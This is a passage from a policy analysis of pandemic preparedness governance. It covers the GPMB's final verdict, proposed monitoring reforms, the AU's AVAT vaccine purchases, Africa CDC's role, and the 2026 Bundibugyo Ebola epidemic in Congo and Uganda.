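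The two studies partly agree. In the reanalysis, mortality was most strongly related to the part of the index that covers a country's general risks, such as political instability and poor infrastructure. Bollyky and colleagues had found that trust mattered. Governance may therefore have affected mortality more than laboratory capacity did.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz and four co-authors argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that some of the most "prepared" countries had responded worst, and that the indices left out inequality, according to Health Policy Watch's *Here is the 'Final Text' of UN Political Declaration on Pandemics*. Workers without sick pay, for example, may be unable to stay home when they are ill.

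The index probably measured capacities that the United States had but its leaders failed to use. That makes a high score weak evidence that a country will cope. A low score is more useful because it comes with a list of missing capacities that somebody could pay for.

### The board's warning and its last verdict

The GPMB published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*, on 18 September 2019. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 million to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Zhang Jixian reported the family with unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan 100 days later.

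Governments largely ignored the warning. They could not have built laboratories or trained nurses in 100 days, but they could have bought masks and tested their plans. The board's own members included Anthony Fauci, a senior US government scientist, and George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency. They understood the warning but could not commit their governments to spending money.

According to the Independent Panel, the board also had too little money and no mandate to report to the World Health Assembly, the World Bank's governing bodies or the United Nations. No meeting of governments therefore had to put its findings on the agenda and respond to them.

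The board later developed a framework of 90 indicators in three groups: risk; prevention, preparedness and resilience; and impact. GPMB's last report, *A World on the Edge* (2026), uses it to examine the effects of six international emergencies over the past decade. Analysts drew on databases, national reports and published studies, and classified trends as improving, worsening or unclear. The board's members then reached their own conclusions from this evidence.

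In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) concluded that the world was no safer from pandemics than a decade earlier. It acknowledged that new initiatives had improved some aspects of preparedness, but thought that political division, ecological disruption and more travel had offset these gains. It also said that development aid had fallen to its lowest level since 2009, that access to vaccines had become slower, and that Ebola and COVID-19 had damaged trust in government.

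The verdict is reasonable, but the evidence for a trend is weak. The 2026 report concentrates on impact, which depends on both the pathogen and how well the world has prepared. These two effects are hard to separate using only six emergencies that involved several different diseases. The evidence is stronger for particular failures, such as the long wait for mpox vaccines that already existed.

### A monitor inside WHO

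The board's ties to WHO and the World Bank gave it access to people and information. They also meant that WHO and the Bank chose the people who would judge them, and that WHO employed the secretariat's staff. According to GPMB, the board's members include the heads of some agencies.

Monitors inside WHO can still be critical. The committee that oversees WHO's emergencies programme has often criticised it, although the committee's reports pass through the Director-General. The GPMB's assessments of the world's preparedness were also critical.

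But it is easier to say that the world is unprepared than to say that a particular agency is. Eight years after the board's founding, the Independent Panel still found that hardly anyone independently or systematically evaluated how WHO, the Pandemic Fund, Gavi, the Global Fund, development banks and regional agencies would perform in a crisis. This may be partly due to the board's ties to WHO and the World Bank, its small budget, and the lack of an accepted way to test an agency's readiness.

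A monitor outside WHO would still need funding. The Independent Panel depends on grants from foundations, and its past supporters include the Gates Foundation, which also funds most of the bodies a monitor would have to judge. Multi-year commitments from several funders and a right to publish without approval would offer some protection from funders' influence. A right to report directly to governments would give the monitor an audience, which the GPMB lacked even when it spoke freely.

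### The survey and the six shifts

In September and October 2025 the board, the Independent Panel and two other organisations sent several thousand people in the field a survey asking what should come next. According to the Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026), 107 responded, but only 35 to 45 gave meaningful answers, and most respondents worked in North America or Europe.

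When asked which existing tools were useful, respondents mentioned the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) and related monitoring under the International Health Regulations 11 times, a scorecard for the 100 Days Mission six times, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) and the Global Health Security Index five times each. One respondent complained that the JEE was voluntary and often subjective. Another thought readiness indices had failed because they didn't account for differences in countries' exposure to particular pathogens.

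Respondents supported, by 41 to five, a mechanism to bring existing monitoring together and fill its gaps, though one wanted to coordinate the tools rather than merge them. Respondents also favoured a separate body to assess pandemic risk. Of some 35 people, 58% preferred a fully independent secretariat for it and 42% preferred one within an organisation such as WHO, a difference of about six people. The survey is a useful collection of expert opinions, but it can't show what governments would accept, especially in the poorer countries that outside experts assess most often.

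The panel then interviewed more than 15 policymakers, academics and officials, and in May 2026 it proposed six shifts in how the world monitors pandemics:

- Divide the work among national, regional and global bodies, and give regional ones more money.
- Agree on what monitoring is for and who should use it.
- Collect the smallest set of measures that can guide decisions, including spending.
- Test whether systems work in practice, instead of whether plans exist.
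- Create a body that combines the evidence on where pandemic risks are growing.
- Hold governments and agencies to account for results, with help and money as incentives.

COVID-19 showed why countries' preparedness should be tested in practice as well as on paper. Health officials can run simulation exercises, review what went wrong after a real outbreak, or measure a country's speed against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify health authorities and seven days to complete an early response. But a country that has had only small outbreaks has not shown that it can manage a large one, and the Independent Panel concedes that nobody yet has a reliable method for predicting how a country will perform.

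The proposal for a risk body addresses a different gap. Scoring countries one at a time is a poor way to anticipate events like the deadly 2026 hantavirus outbreak on a remote cruise ship, which required a costly multinational operation. A body that combined research on animals, travel, climate and laboratories might do better, but it would still have to persuade governments to spend money on a danger they had never seen.

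Dividing the work among three levels could easily add to the fragmentation it is meant to fix. A national assessment would have to influence a regional review and then a global one before it affected funding. The panel wants each level to have a distinct task, but the existing tools also began with distinct purposes, and that did not prevent fragmentation. A simpler first step would be for the Pandemic Fund and other donors to agree on one assessment for all their applications, so that a ministry fills in only one set of forms.

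### The successor that states did not create

The GPMB's mandate ends in 2026. In July 2023 it urged states to write effective monitoring into both the Pandemic Agreement and the amended health regulations, but negotiators dropped an independent monitor from the agreement. The committee of states that oversees the amended regulations can help improve the measures, but its members are the governments it would monitor.

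Advocates then hoped that the UN political declaration would provide for a successor to the GPMB. The draft of July 2026 recognised the need for WHO to streamline its monitoring tools and for better scientific evidence. But Friends of the High-Level Meeting, a group that the Independent Panel helps to run, criticised the draft in *As Ebola Deaths Rise, the UN Pandemic Declaration Must Deliver Measurable Commitments* (2026) for ignoring gaps in the monitoring of finance, fair access to vaccines and operational readiness. The group urged states to decide how to replace the GPMB.

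States brought forward the review of their progress. The July draft scheduled the Secretary-General's report for the General Assembly's 2030–2031 session. Negotiators later cut the wait from five years to three, according to Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting*.

Governments had planned to approve the non-binding declaration by consensus on 25 September. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that the United States refused, objecting to what it called "divisive ideologies" and to references to the unfinished talks on sharing pathogens. The European Union objected to language on overriding patents. When the Assembly voted in October, Argentina, Israel and the United States opposed the declaration, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained, according to allAfrica's *General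 Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*.

After the vote, Friends of the High-Level Meeting on PPPR welcomed a review during the session that begins in September 2028, but complained that the text had few measurable or time-bound commitments. Their statement does not mention a successor to the GPMB, though they would probably have welcomed one if states had agreed to it. A single review by the Assembly is a poor substitute for a standing monitor that can issue a warning in any year.

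The division of labour contributed to the duplication among monitoring tools, but states bear most of the blame for leaving the GPMB without a replacement, since they had known for years when its mandate would end. The Pandemic Agreement provides for a mechanism to help states implement the agreement. According to the Independent Panel, this mechanism will be set up only at the second conference of the parties, six years after the agreement enters into force. States cannot sign the agreement until they finish its annex on sharing pathogens, which the World Health Assembly will take up again in May 2027. Even if the agreement entered into force that year, the mechanism would not exist until 2033.

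## Africa CDC and African vaccine purchasing

African leaders set up their own COVID-19 vaccine buyer instead of waiting for the global bodies to be repaired. A public health agency they had created after an earlier disaster helped them. By December 2020 the G20 countries had bought enough vaccine for 90% of their people. A year later the 55 member states of the African Union (AU) had obtained enough for about 19% of theirs, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. COVAX was meant to narrow that gap but delivered late, after the African buyer had been set up.

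That agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), began work in 2017, after Ebola in West Africa had shown how heavily the continent relied on foreign experts. It is based in Addis Ababa and has five regional centres, and the AU made it autonomous in 2022, according to Radio Generation's *Africa CDC gains direct access to Pandemic Fund after landmark accreditation*. It helps governments with surveillance, laboratories and emergency staff, and WHO's regional office for Africa does much of the same work.

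Tests and protective equipment were the first supplies to run short in the pandemic. *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* records that rich countries could run about 6 tests a day per 1,000 people, while the poorest could run 0.08. In 2020 the AU launched the Africa Medical Supplies Platform, a non-profit website through which governments could order supplies together instead of competing as 55 small customers. Strive Masiyiwa, a telecoms businessman and the AU's special envoy, led the work. Governments later ordered vaccines through the same website.

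### A guarantee in place of cash

In August 2020 the AU formed a ten-member vaccine task team (AVATT) under South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, and in November it set up the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT) to sign contracts. In the trust's main deal, on 28 March 2021, Johnson & Johnson agreed to supply 220 million doses of its single-shot vaccine, with an option for 180 million more (AVATT, *Africa Signs Historic Agreement with Johnson & Johnson for 400 Million Doses*, 2021).

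Dozens of governments with strained budgets could give a manufacturer little certainty of being paid. The African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank), a trade bank owned by African governments and other investors, therefore guaranteed the purchase with a $2 billion facility, or about $9 for each of the first 220 million doses. Governments ordered in advance, with shares based on population. They could pay in cash or have Afreximbank pay and then repay it over five years, whether or not they qualified for the World Bank's vaccine loans, according to *Innovative health financing mechanisms*. UNICEF signed the supply contract with Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen in July and arranged the shipping.

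The guarantee let AVAT sign before any government had paid for a dose, so AVAT avoided the cash shortage that had limited Gavi's early contracts. But African governments had to pay for AVAT's doses, while donors paid for COVAX's doses for the poorest countries. The guarantee also did not cover the whole deal. Afreximbank's president, Benedict Oramah, said the bank was still looking for money to finance the extra 180 million doses.

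Four organisations took part in this purchase, and the handovers between them seem to have worked. Johnson & Johnson (2021) had promised deliveries from the third quarter of 2021, and monthly shipments began on 5 August, according to UNECA's *Africa announces the rollout of 400m vaccine doses* (2021).

### What 400 million doses would have covered

Africa CDC wanted to vaccinate at least 60% of Africans, which it put at 750 million people. The rest follows from that figure:

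750 million ÷ 0.60 = 1.25 billion people

400 million ÷ 1.25 billion = 32%

220 million ÷ 1.25 billion ≈ 18%

The vaccine needed only one shot, so 400 million doses could cover 400 million people, or about 32% of Africa's population. Donors had promised to cover another 27% through COVAX, which would have brought the total to 59%, almost exactly the target. Without the option, the total would have been 45%.

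The table shows the vaccines that arrived, using figures from *Progress with COVID-19 vaccination in the WHO African Region in 2021*, *COVID-19 Vaccination in the WHO African Region* and *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage*. All three cover WHO's African Region, which leaves out eight AU members, including Egypt and Morocco, so they understate AVAT's total somewhat.

| By the end of | Doses from all sources | From AVAT | From COVAX |
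|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 341 million | 22 million (7%) | 200 million (59%) |
| 2022 | 770 million | 72 million (9%) | 512 million (67%) |
| 2023 | 860 million | about 129 million (15%) | about 550 million (64%) |

The last row implies that AVAT supplied around 57 million of the 90 million doses that arrived in 2023, when few people still wanted a vaccine. Some of that increase probably comes from a change in how officials classified deliveries.

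UNICEF (2021) expected 35 million AVAT doses in 2021. Health Policy Watch reported that Africa CDC forecast 44.6 million for the first three months of 2022, but the region received only about 50 million from AVAT in that whole year. By the end of 2022, AVAT had delivered roughly a third of the 220 million doses in the contract. COVAX, despite its failings, had delivered seven times as many doses as AVAT.

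The cause of the shortfall changed. In 2021 countries wanted more vaccine than they could get. By the end of 2022 they had used only 70% of the doses they had received, and 35 countries had reported expired doses.

AVAT gave governments a way to order vaccine without depending on donors. But a regional buyer can't create doses during a shortage, and AVAT was ordering from a company that COVAX was also trying to buy from. Africa CDC also moved doses from countries that could not use them to countries that could, according to *Between Ambitious Strategies and Reality*. This saved vaccine that would otherwise have expired, and it is easier for a body in regular contact with every health ministry on the continent than for a global one.

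### The factory in Gqeberha

Most of AVAT's doses were supposed to come from the drug company Aspen's plant in Gqeberha, South Africa. The plant filled vials with vaccine substance from Johnson & Johnson, which decided where the vials went. In mid-2021 Johnson & Johnson was sending millions of vials to Europe while South Africa waited for most of its own order. South Africa's contract barred the government from restricting exports. After an outcry, African and European leaders agreed in September that the plant's output would stay in Africa and that Europe would return some of the doses.

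India had faced a similar choice that April and stopped exports from the Serum Institute, which kept doses for Indians. South Africa also had a factory, but it had signed away its power to stop exports. Neither arrangement gave the rest of Africa much security, since a South African export ban could have cut off other African countries as easily as Europe.

Aspen then negotiated a licence to sell the vaccine under its own brand, Aspenovax, and to choose its customers, according to Engineering News' *Aspen’s Covid flop bodes ill for Africa’s vaccine making drive*. The licence came too late. By April 2022 Aspen had received no orders from the continent, and governments preferred free doses, according to Health Policy Watch's *Call to Save African Vaccine Producer Aspen*. Kriesch's *Africa's Covid-19 Vaccine Production Line in Jeopardy* reports that development agencies had lent Aspen $634 million,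 and that Aspen never made the more than 200 million doses a year it had said it could make for Johnson & Johnson.

Africa CDC's deputy director, Ahmed Ogwell Ouma, blamed large vaccine purchasers for failing to commit to African producers (Devex's *System 'skews' against African vaccine producers*). His criticism was fair for 2021, when an early order with guaranteed delivery to Africa might have changed where the doses went. But by the spring of 2022, COVAX was trying to get out of existing contracts, and more vaccine from Aspen would have meant more waste. African governments did not order from Aspen either, so a better global purchaser would not by itself have saved the production line.

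The AU still wants African factories to meet at least 60% of the continent's needs for health products by 2040. At the time of Aspen's troubles, they met about 1% of its vaccine needs. Manufacturers may be building too much of the wrong kind of capacity. CHAI's *AVM Supply Demand Landscape* (2025), an industry survey, found that installed capacity for filling vials already exceeded both expected demand and the AU's target, while capacity for making vaccine substance was too small. With many filling lines and little substance, Africa would be in Aspen's position again in the next pandemic.

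Two schemes try to provide the customers that African vaccine manufacturers lack. Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, launched in 2024 with up to $1.2 billion over ten years, pays manufacturers when WHO approves a vaccine and again when they win orders through UNICEF, so a company earns nothing from the scheme for an idle factory. In February 2026 the AU's heads of state were still urging members to support it, according to Africa CDC (2026).

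The other scheme is the African Pooled Procurement Mechanism, which extends AVAT's approach to ordinary medicines and vaccines. Leaders described it as a "Buy African" tool in the African Union's *Presidential Declaration On Advancing Local Manufacturing of Health Products in Africa* (2026). Africa CDC's *CPHIA 2026 Closes in Addis Ababa* (2026) reported that Botswana, South Sudan and Sudan signed up in November 2026. At the same conference, Ghana promised $1 billion over four years for manufacturing. Zambia had already broken ground on a cholera vaccine plant, which will start by filling vials. Five southern African countries also joined a separate, smaller regional purchasing pool. Manufacturers therefore have two negotiators to deal with, which undermines the purpose of pooling unless the two pools agree on who buys what.

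### Two alarms over mpox

On 13 August 2024, as a new variant of mpox spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to its neighbours, Africa CDC declared mpox a "public health emergency of continental security". It was the first time Africa CDC had used this power, which the AU's Executive Council gave it in July 2022. CIDRAP's *Africa CDC declares public health emergency for mpox* noted that WHO's Emergency Committee was already due to meet the next day. The Director-General declared an international emergency on the day of that meeting. Africa CDC's announcement did not prompt the meeting, though it may have added pressure.

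Jean Kaseya, Africa CDC's director-general, wanted the mpox emergency declaration to let Africa lead and coordinate its own response. He also hoped it would prevent a repeat of COVID-19, when rich countries kept vaccines for themselves, according to Think Global Health's *Africa CDC Declares Mpox Emergency*. The declaration could do little about vaccines directly, because a continental declaration did not affect the WHO approval that Gavi and UNICEF were waiting for.

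WHO and Africa CDC declared mpox emergencies a day apart. WHO ended its emergency in September 2025, and Africa CDC ended its own in January 2026. Both decisions were defensible, because an outbreak can remain dangerous to a region after it has stopped threatening the rest of the world. But for four months, health ministers in affected countries heard from one agency that mpox was an emergency and from the other that it no longer was. The disagreement did little visible harm, perhaps because neither declaration obliges a government to do anything.

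WHO's *Mpox Continental Preparedness and Response Plan for Africa* sets out an agreement between Africa CDC and WHO to lead the response together, with a single plan, budget and monitoring framework. Donors could look at one budget and ministries could prepare one set of reports, a change from the confused command in West Africa in 2014.

It is unclear whether the plan shortened the epidemic. Neither agency appears to have published an independent evaluation of it. The AU's heads of state commended Africa CDC's management in February 2026, but the AU is Africa CDC's parent body. The long wait for mpox vaccines counts against the response as a whole, though most of that wait came before the joint plan existed.

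### A backup or another claimant

Supporters of the regional layer say that it is closer to outbreaks and has influence with presidents. Ramaphosa personally opened the talks with Johnson & Johnson, which WHO's regional director could hardly have asked him to do on WHO's behalf. A former Africa CDC staff member writes on allAfrica that two thirds of AU states now run event-based surveillance. The same article describes Africa CDC and WHO again sharing an arrangement, this time to run the incident team for the 2026 Ebola epidemic, with a joint plan following in June. As WHO loses staff, it seems sensible to have a second agency that already knows the ministries as a backup.

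Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. *African leadership is critical in responding to public health threats* cites AVAT's purchase of 400 million doses as a success, but that number includes the option, and most of the doses never arrived. The allAfrica article, written early in the Ebola epidemic, said the African system was working. By November, Congo had more than 10,000 confirmed cases and 5,000 deaths, according to Yeni Safak's *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed*. War and the lack of a licensed vaccine would have made that epidemic hard for anyone to stop, so it does not show that the regional layer failed, but there is still no known case of the layer containing a large epidemic.

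Sceptics point out that WHO already has a regional office for Africa, and that a second agency with much the same tasks asks the same ministries for data and the same donors for money. Kaseya's aim of leading the response overlaps with what WHO regards as its own job, and a joint team does not settle who decides when the two leaders disagree. Mandates can also overlap within the AU. In February 2026 its Assembly reaffirmed that the mandates of Africa CDC and the African Medicines Agency, the AU's body for drug regulation, did not conflict, which suggests that someone had doubted it.

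The case for a regional agency as a backup is strongest in purchasing. AVAT had its own contract and its own bank, and would have kept buying vaccines if COVAX had collapsed. In the field, patients gain little from a second headquarters that draws on the same experts, and a dispute over command could delay the response by days. The joint team is a reasonable answer if the agencies decide beforehand which of them makes the final decisions on deployments and supplies. A regional agency with its own money can also insist on a say in how a response is run, while one that relies on WHO's donors mostly competes for their attention.

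### The African Epidemic Fund

Africa CDC's own money is supposed to come from the African Epidemic Fund. Heads of state agreed to create the fund in February 2022, but Devex's *African Union finally approves framework for Africa CDC epidemics fund* reports that the AU took three years to approve its operating rules. The fund opened in March 2025. According to Medical Brief, Africa CDC manages it under a governing board and can release money without approval from any AU body. That should allow it to fund outbreak responses quickly.

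Known contributions to the fund are small. Angola gives $5 million a year. Africa recorded 164 public health events in 2023, according to P4H, and Angola's contribution would come to about $30,000 per event if spread across that many. South Africa pledged $2.5 million for Ebola through the fund in May 2026, three days after WHO's declaration (Africa CDC).

African governments have raised more outside the fund. By July, they and other domestic sources had raised about $110 million for Ebola and other outbreaks, according to B&FT's *Africa mobilises US$110m for Ebola response as health sovereignty agenda gains momentum* (2026). By September, all partners had promised roughly $2.9 billion for Ebola, including $886 million from the United States alone (Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026)). African money can pay for the first teams and vehicles, but the size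 of a large response still depends on foreign donors.

The fund overlaps with one that WHO's African members have had since 2012, the African Public Health Emergency Fund, which WHO's *Progress report on the Framework document* (2025) describes as a regional mechanism for timely response. Many of the same governments are therefore asked to pay into two African funds for nearly the same purpose, on top of their dues to WHO and the AU.

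Access to global funding may matter more. In 2026 the Pandemic Fund accredited Africa CDC to receive and manage its grants directly, the first AU institution to qualify, according to Africa CDC. African governments can now apply with Africa CDC as their partner instead of WHO or a development bank. Africa CDC also wants representation in the Pandemic Fund, Gavi and CEPI. If it gets a say in the Pandemic Fund's decisions while running projects with the fund's money, it will have the same conflict of interest as the World Bank.

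## The 2026 Ebola epidemic as a test of the whole system

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda each declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and stopped the spread in about two months. Congo had 12,366 by 29 November, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 was larger. The true figures may be much higher, because health workers cannot follow patients properly where there is fighting.

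WHO, Africa CDC, CEPI, Gavi and the Pandemic Fund all worked on the epidemic at the same time. Few people had prepared for the virus that caused it. Scientists first identified the virus in western Uganda in 2007, and before 2026 it had caused two known outbreaks, with 193 recorded cases in total.

### Signals before the alert

Boston University runs BEACON, an open-access service that, like ProMED, collects early reports of outbreaks. Its funders include CEPI and the Gates Foundation. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four events that BEACON reported in the ten weeks before the declaration. All four involved illness resembling viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola.

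| Date | Place | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, Congo | One suspected Ebola case, which the health ministry acknowledged that evening | No public laboratory result |
| 10 March | Bulape, Kasaï, Congo | One death after vomiting blood; several others in the village with similar symptoms | Unofficial report of a negative Ebola test |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi | 35 people ill, five of whom died | Negative for more than 200 pathogens; sequencing still pending |
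| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever |

Bhadelia and colleagues are concerned that no authority published what the illness was in any of the four clusters. They do not claim that these were early cases of the same epidemic. Kasaï is far from Ituri, the north-eastern province where the epidemic took hold, and such clusters often turn out to be more common diseases. But a negative Ebola test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the standard test at the laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus.

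In April, four health workers died within four days in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in Ituri. Mukesh Kapila, a columnist for Health Policy Watch, argues in *DRC's Ebola Lessons* that this was a classic sign of haemorrhagic fever, since malaria and typhoid mostly kill patients rather than the people caring for them. The official investigation at first traced the outbreak to a nurse in Bunia who, depending on the account, fell ill or died on 24 April.

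WHO received an alert on 5 May. Samples taken that day tested negative in Bunia, but the national laboratory in Kinshasa, on the other side of the country, later found the virus in eight of the first 13 samples it received. When Africa CDC announced the outbreak on 15 May, there were already 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths. Think Global Health (2026) calculates that this was five times the size of the West African outbreak when health officials announced it in March 2014.

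The US disease control agency estimated that the first person fell ill around 1 April. If so, the virus spread for 34 days before WHO heard of it, and for ten more before the public did. Genetic analysis also suggested at least six weeks of spread.

Most of the delay therefore came before any global body had an alert to pass on. Kapila suspects "crossed wires over too many switchboards", but the offices he names in Geneva, Brazzaville, Kinshasa and Berlin all belong to WHO. The four unresolved signals are better evidence against the division of labour. An informal network reported them, and governments tested for the most likely causes. When those tests came back negative, nobody clearly had the job of finding out what the patients had. States could give that job to WHO or Africa CDC, but somebody would have to pay for sequencing samples from many clusters, most of which would never have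 become epidemics.

### The declaration

Tedros declared the international emergency on 17 May, according to WHO's formal determination, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). He also told reporters on 20 May that he had declared it early on Sunday, the 17th (WHO, 2026). Other sources give different dates. NUS Medicine's *WHO Disease Outbreak News* (2026) gives 16 May, probably because WHO's first notice about the emergency carried that date, and allAfrica's *Uganda* quotes Tedros himself giving the 18th.

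He was the first Director-General to do so before convening the Emergency Committee. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The committee met afterwards, and WHO published its recommendations on 22 May. Africa CDC had declared a continental emergency on 18 May.

WHO declared an emergency two days after the outbreak was publicly confirmed. In January 2020, the emergency committee's hesitation alone delayed the declaration by eight days. Some critics still blame WHO for keeping quiet between 5 and 15 May. Waiting for a laboratory result is normally sensible, since most rumours of Ebola prove false, but it was riskier here because the local test could not detect the virus. The emergency was still in force in late November, after the committee's third meeting.

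### Vaccines for a neglected virus

Nobody had licensed a vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus in the 19 years since its discovery. There were so few recorded cases that companies had almost no market, and funders were more worried about deadlier viruses. A single global agency would have had to make the same choice with the same information.

IPPS, the secretariat that promotes the 100 Days Mission, counts from 17 May, according to its *Day Zero* (2026), so day 100 was 25 August. ChAdOx1 BDBV, which Oxford University developed with the Serum Institute of India, is the first vaccine designed for the virus. It entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, day 197. CEPI is funding the development of both this vaccine and Moderna's mRNA-1469, according to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Libnanews' *Ebola* (2026) reports that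 Moderna has been testing its vaccine in healthy adults in Canada since August, and that a similar trial in Uganda that includes children began on 27 November. Doses for the efficacy trial have reached Congo.

That trial, called Tumaini, can test several vaccines and offers vaccination to the contacts of confirmed patients. Congo's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead it. They plan to start with 200 volunteers for ChAdOx1 BDBV, and a WHO official hopes for first results in January 2027, according to Vidal's *Ebola* (2026). The vaccine entered the trial fairly quickly. WHO announced on 4 November that its independent advisers had recommended the two new vaccines, Congo's regulator approved ChAdOx1 BDBV, and the first volunteers received it 26 days after the announcement.

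Ervebo, Merck's licensed vaccine against the more common Zaire species of Ebola virus, has been in the same trial since October. The first shipment reached Kinshasa on 21 August, at least 41 days before the trial began. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that laboratory and animal tests suggest some protection against Bundibugyo virus. There are also early signs that vaccines against the Zaire species produce an immune response that partly recognises Bundibugyo virus. Only the trial can establish whether vaccinated people are less likely to fall ill.

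A vaccine ready on day 100 would have arrived before more than half of Congo's confirmed cases. The country had 5,794 by 26 August, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and recorded another 6,572 by 29 November. But vaccinating contacts only works if responders know who the contacts are. In mid-November, Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, said that more than 80% of new cases were in people who weren't on any contact list (The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026)). An effective vaccine would therefore have prevented far fewer than 6,572 cases unless responders had offered it well beyond known contacts.

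The next hand-off is already under way. Vidal reports that Gavi has committed to buying 1.5 million vaccine doses, though no one yet knows which vaccine works. MSF wants the price to cover manufacturing costs plus a reasonable profit. Researchers are also testing Gilead's antiviral pill obeldesivir in people recently exposed to the virus.

### Pledges and payments

By 19 May, WHO had released $3.9 million for emergency work. Larger sums were less certain, and on 28 May Africa CDC complained that early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week. The Pandemic Fund's emergency money followed a day later, but most of it came from grants the fund had already given.

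On 5 June, WHO and Africa CDC launched a joint plan that sought $518 million for June to November. Its work in Congo and in countries at risk included surveillance, laboratories, clinical care, logistics and research (WHO, 2026). By September, donors had pledged $2.9 billion, more than five times what the plan sought. In November, however, Yeni Safak reported Africa CDC's warning that two thirds of the pledged funds had not been paid out. If the warning referred to the same pledges, donors had paid out a little under $1 billion.

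There seems to be no reliable public record of who paid what and when. Kapila wrote in September that nobody could say for sure how much money had arrived or what it had bought. The division of labour probably contributed to this, because each agency has its own donors and accounts, and donors don't have to pay through one channel even when there is a joint budget. But donors are mainly responsible for the gap between what they promised and what they paid. The responding agencies acknowledged in November that late pay for frontline workers was creating tension and slowing the response.

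In late November, the two agencies issued an updated plan through May 2027. It needs $1.576 billion over six months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). That is about $263 million a month, three times the rate in the first plan.

### Four readings of the same reports

Congo's government leads the response. In a statement on 15 November, published as allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the agencies said that WHO directs the technical health work and the wider humanitarian system helps with access and logistics. WHO and Africa CDC have a joint team that supports the response across affected and threatened countries. They call this arrangement "One Response", according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC, WHO launch continental Ebola preparedness, response plan* (2026). Kapila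 counts 119 partners in WHO's health cluster in Congo alone.

In September, the leaders of the response disagreed publicly about whether the epidemic was receding, though they were all reading the same daily reports. Kapila describes the dispute in *DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Congo's health minister saw encouraging signs since a peak in the week of 3–9 August. The UN coordinator thought it was too early to call that a peak. Africa CDC's scientists pointed out that cases were falling in some zones and rising in others. Tedros was cautiously optimistic but noted that the outbreak was still growing.

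Later counts help settle the argument. The table gives weekly averages calculated from running totals. The figures for 30 July come from Langtree's *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (2026), those for 23 September from The Rio Times, those for 29 November from Xinhua, and the rest from WHO.

| Period in 2026 | New confirmed cases | Cases per week | Deaths per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 26 August | 2,189 | 568 | 311 |
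| 26 August to 23 September | 2,096 | 524 | 253 |
| 23 September to 6 October | 838 | 451 | 219 |
| 6 October to 17 November | 2,885 | 481 | 246 |
| 17 to 29 November | 753 | 439 | 236 |

New cases had begun to fall, as the minister said, but the coordinator was right to be wary, because the decline largely stopped in October while the virus moved into new areas. WHO, like Africa CDC's scientists before it, found clear signs of a slowdown in some places and growth in others.

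Kapila accepts that each leader was right within their own remit. He argues that a government has to show that its strategy works, while a coordinator has to keep agencies from losing interest. He still thinks the disagreement confused the public when clear information could save lives, and he wants an independent body to judge how such crises are going. A single agency would have spoken more consistently, but it would have had the same uncertain data and perhaps a stronger temptation to announce success. The public was better informed here because it heard the coordinator's doubts.

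The evidence on the response is also mixed. The agencies reported that they had controlled most of the early centres of the epidemic and halved new cases in Bunia. The number of laboratories had grown from two to more than two dozen, and there were almost 2,000 treatment beds. But many patients never reached a bed. In the three weeks to 17 November, 452 of 720 deaths, or 63%, occurred outside treatment centres (WHO, 2026), down from 71% in late September and early October.

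Kaseya called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure" on the same day that the agencies published their more hopeful statement. MSF thought that the response in North Kivu was too slow and that Haut-Uélé province had been "dramatically overlooked", according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). If MSF is right about Haut-Uélé, the joint plan failed at one of the purposes of a shared plan, which is to make sure that some agency covers every affected area.

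### Uganda and Congo compared

Uganda's health ministry reviewed its own response in July using the 7-1-7 targets. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, report the results:

- Detection took six days against a target of seven. The first infected person crossed the border on 8 May, and a community leader alerted the head of the health service on 14 May.
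- Notification took less than a day, as the target requires.
- The early response took two days against a target of seven. It comprised seven actions, including laboratory confirmation, infection control and setting up a coordination mechanism.

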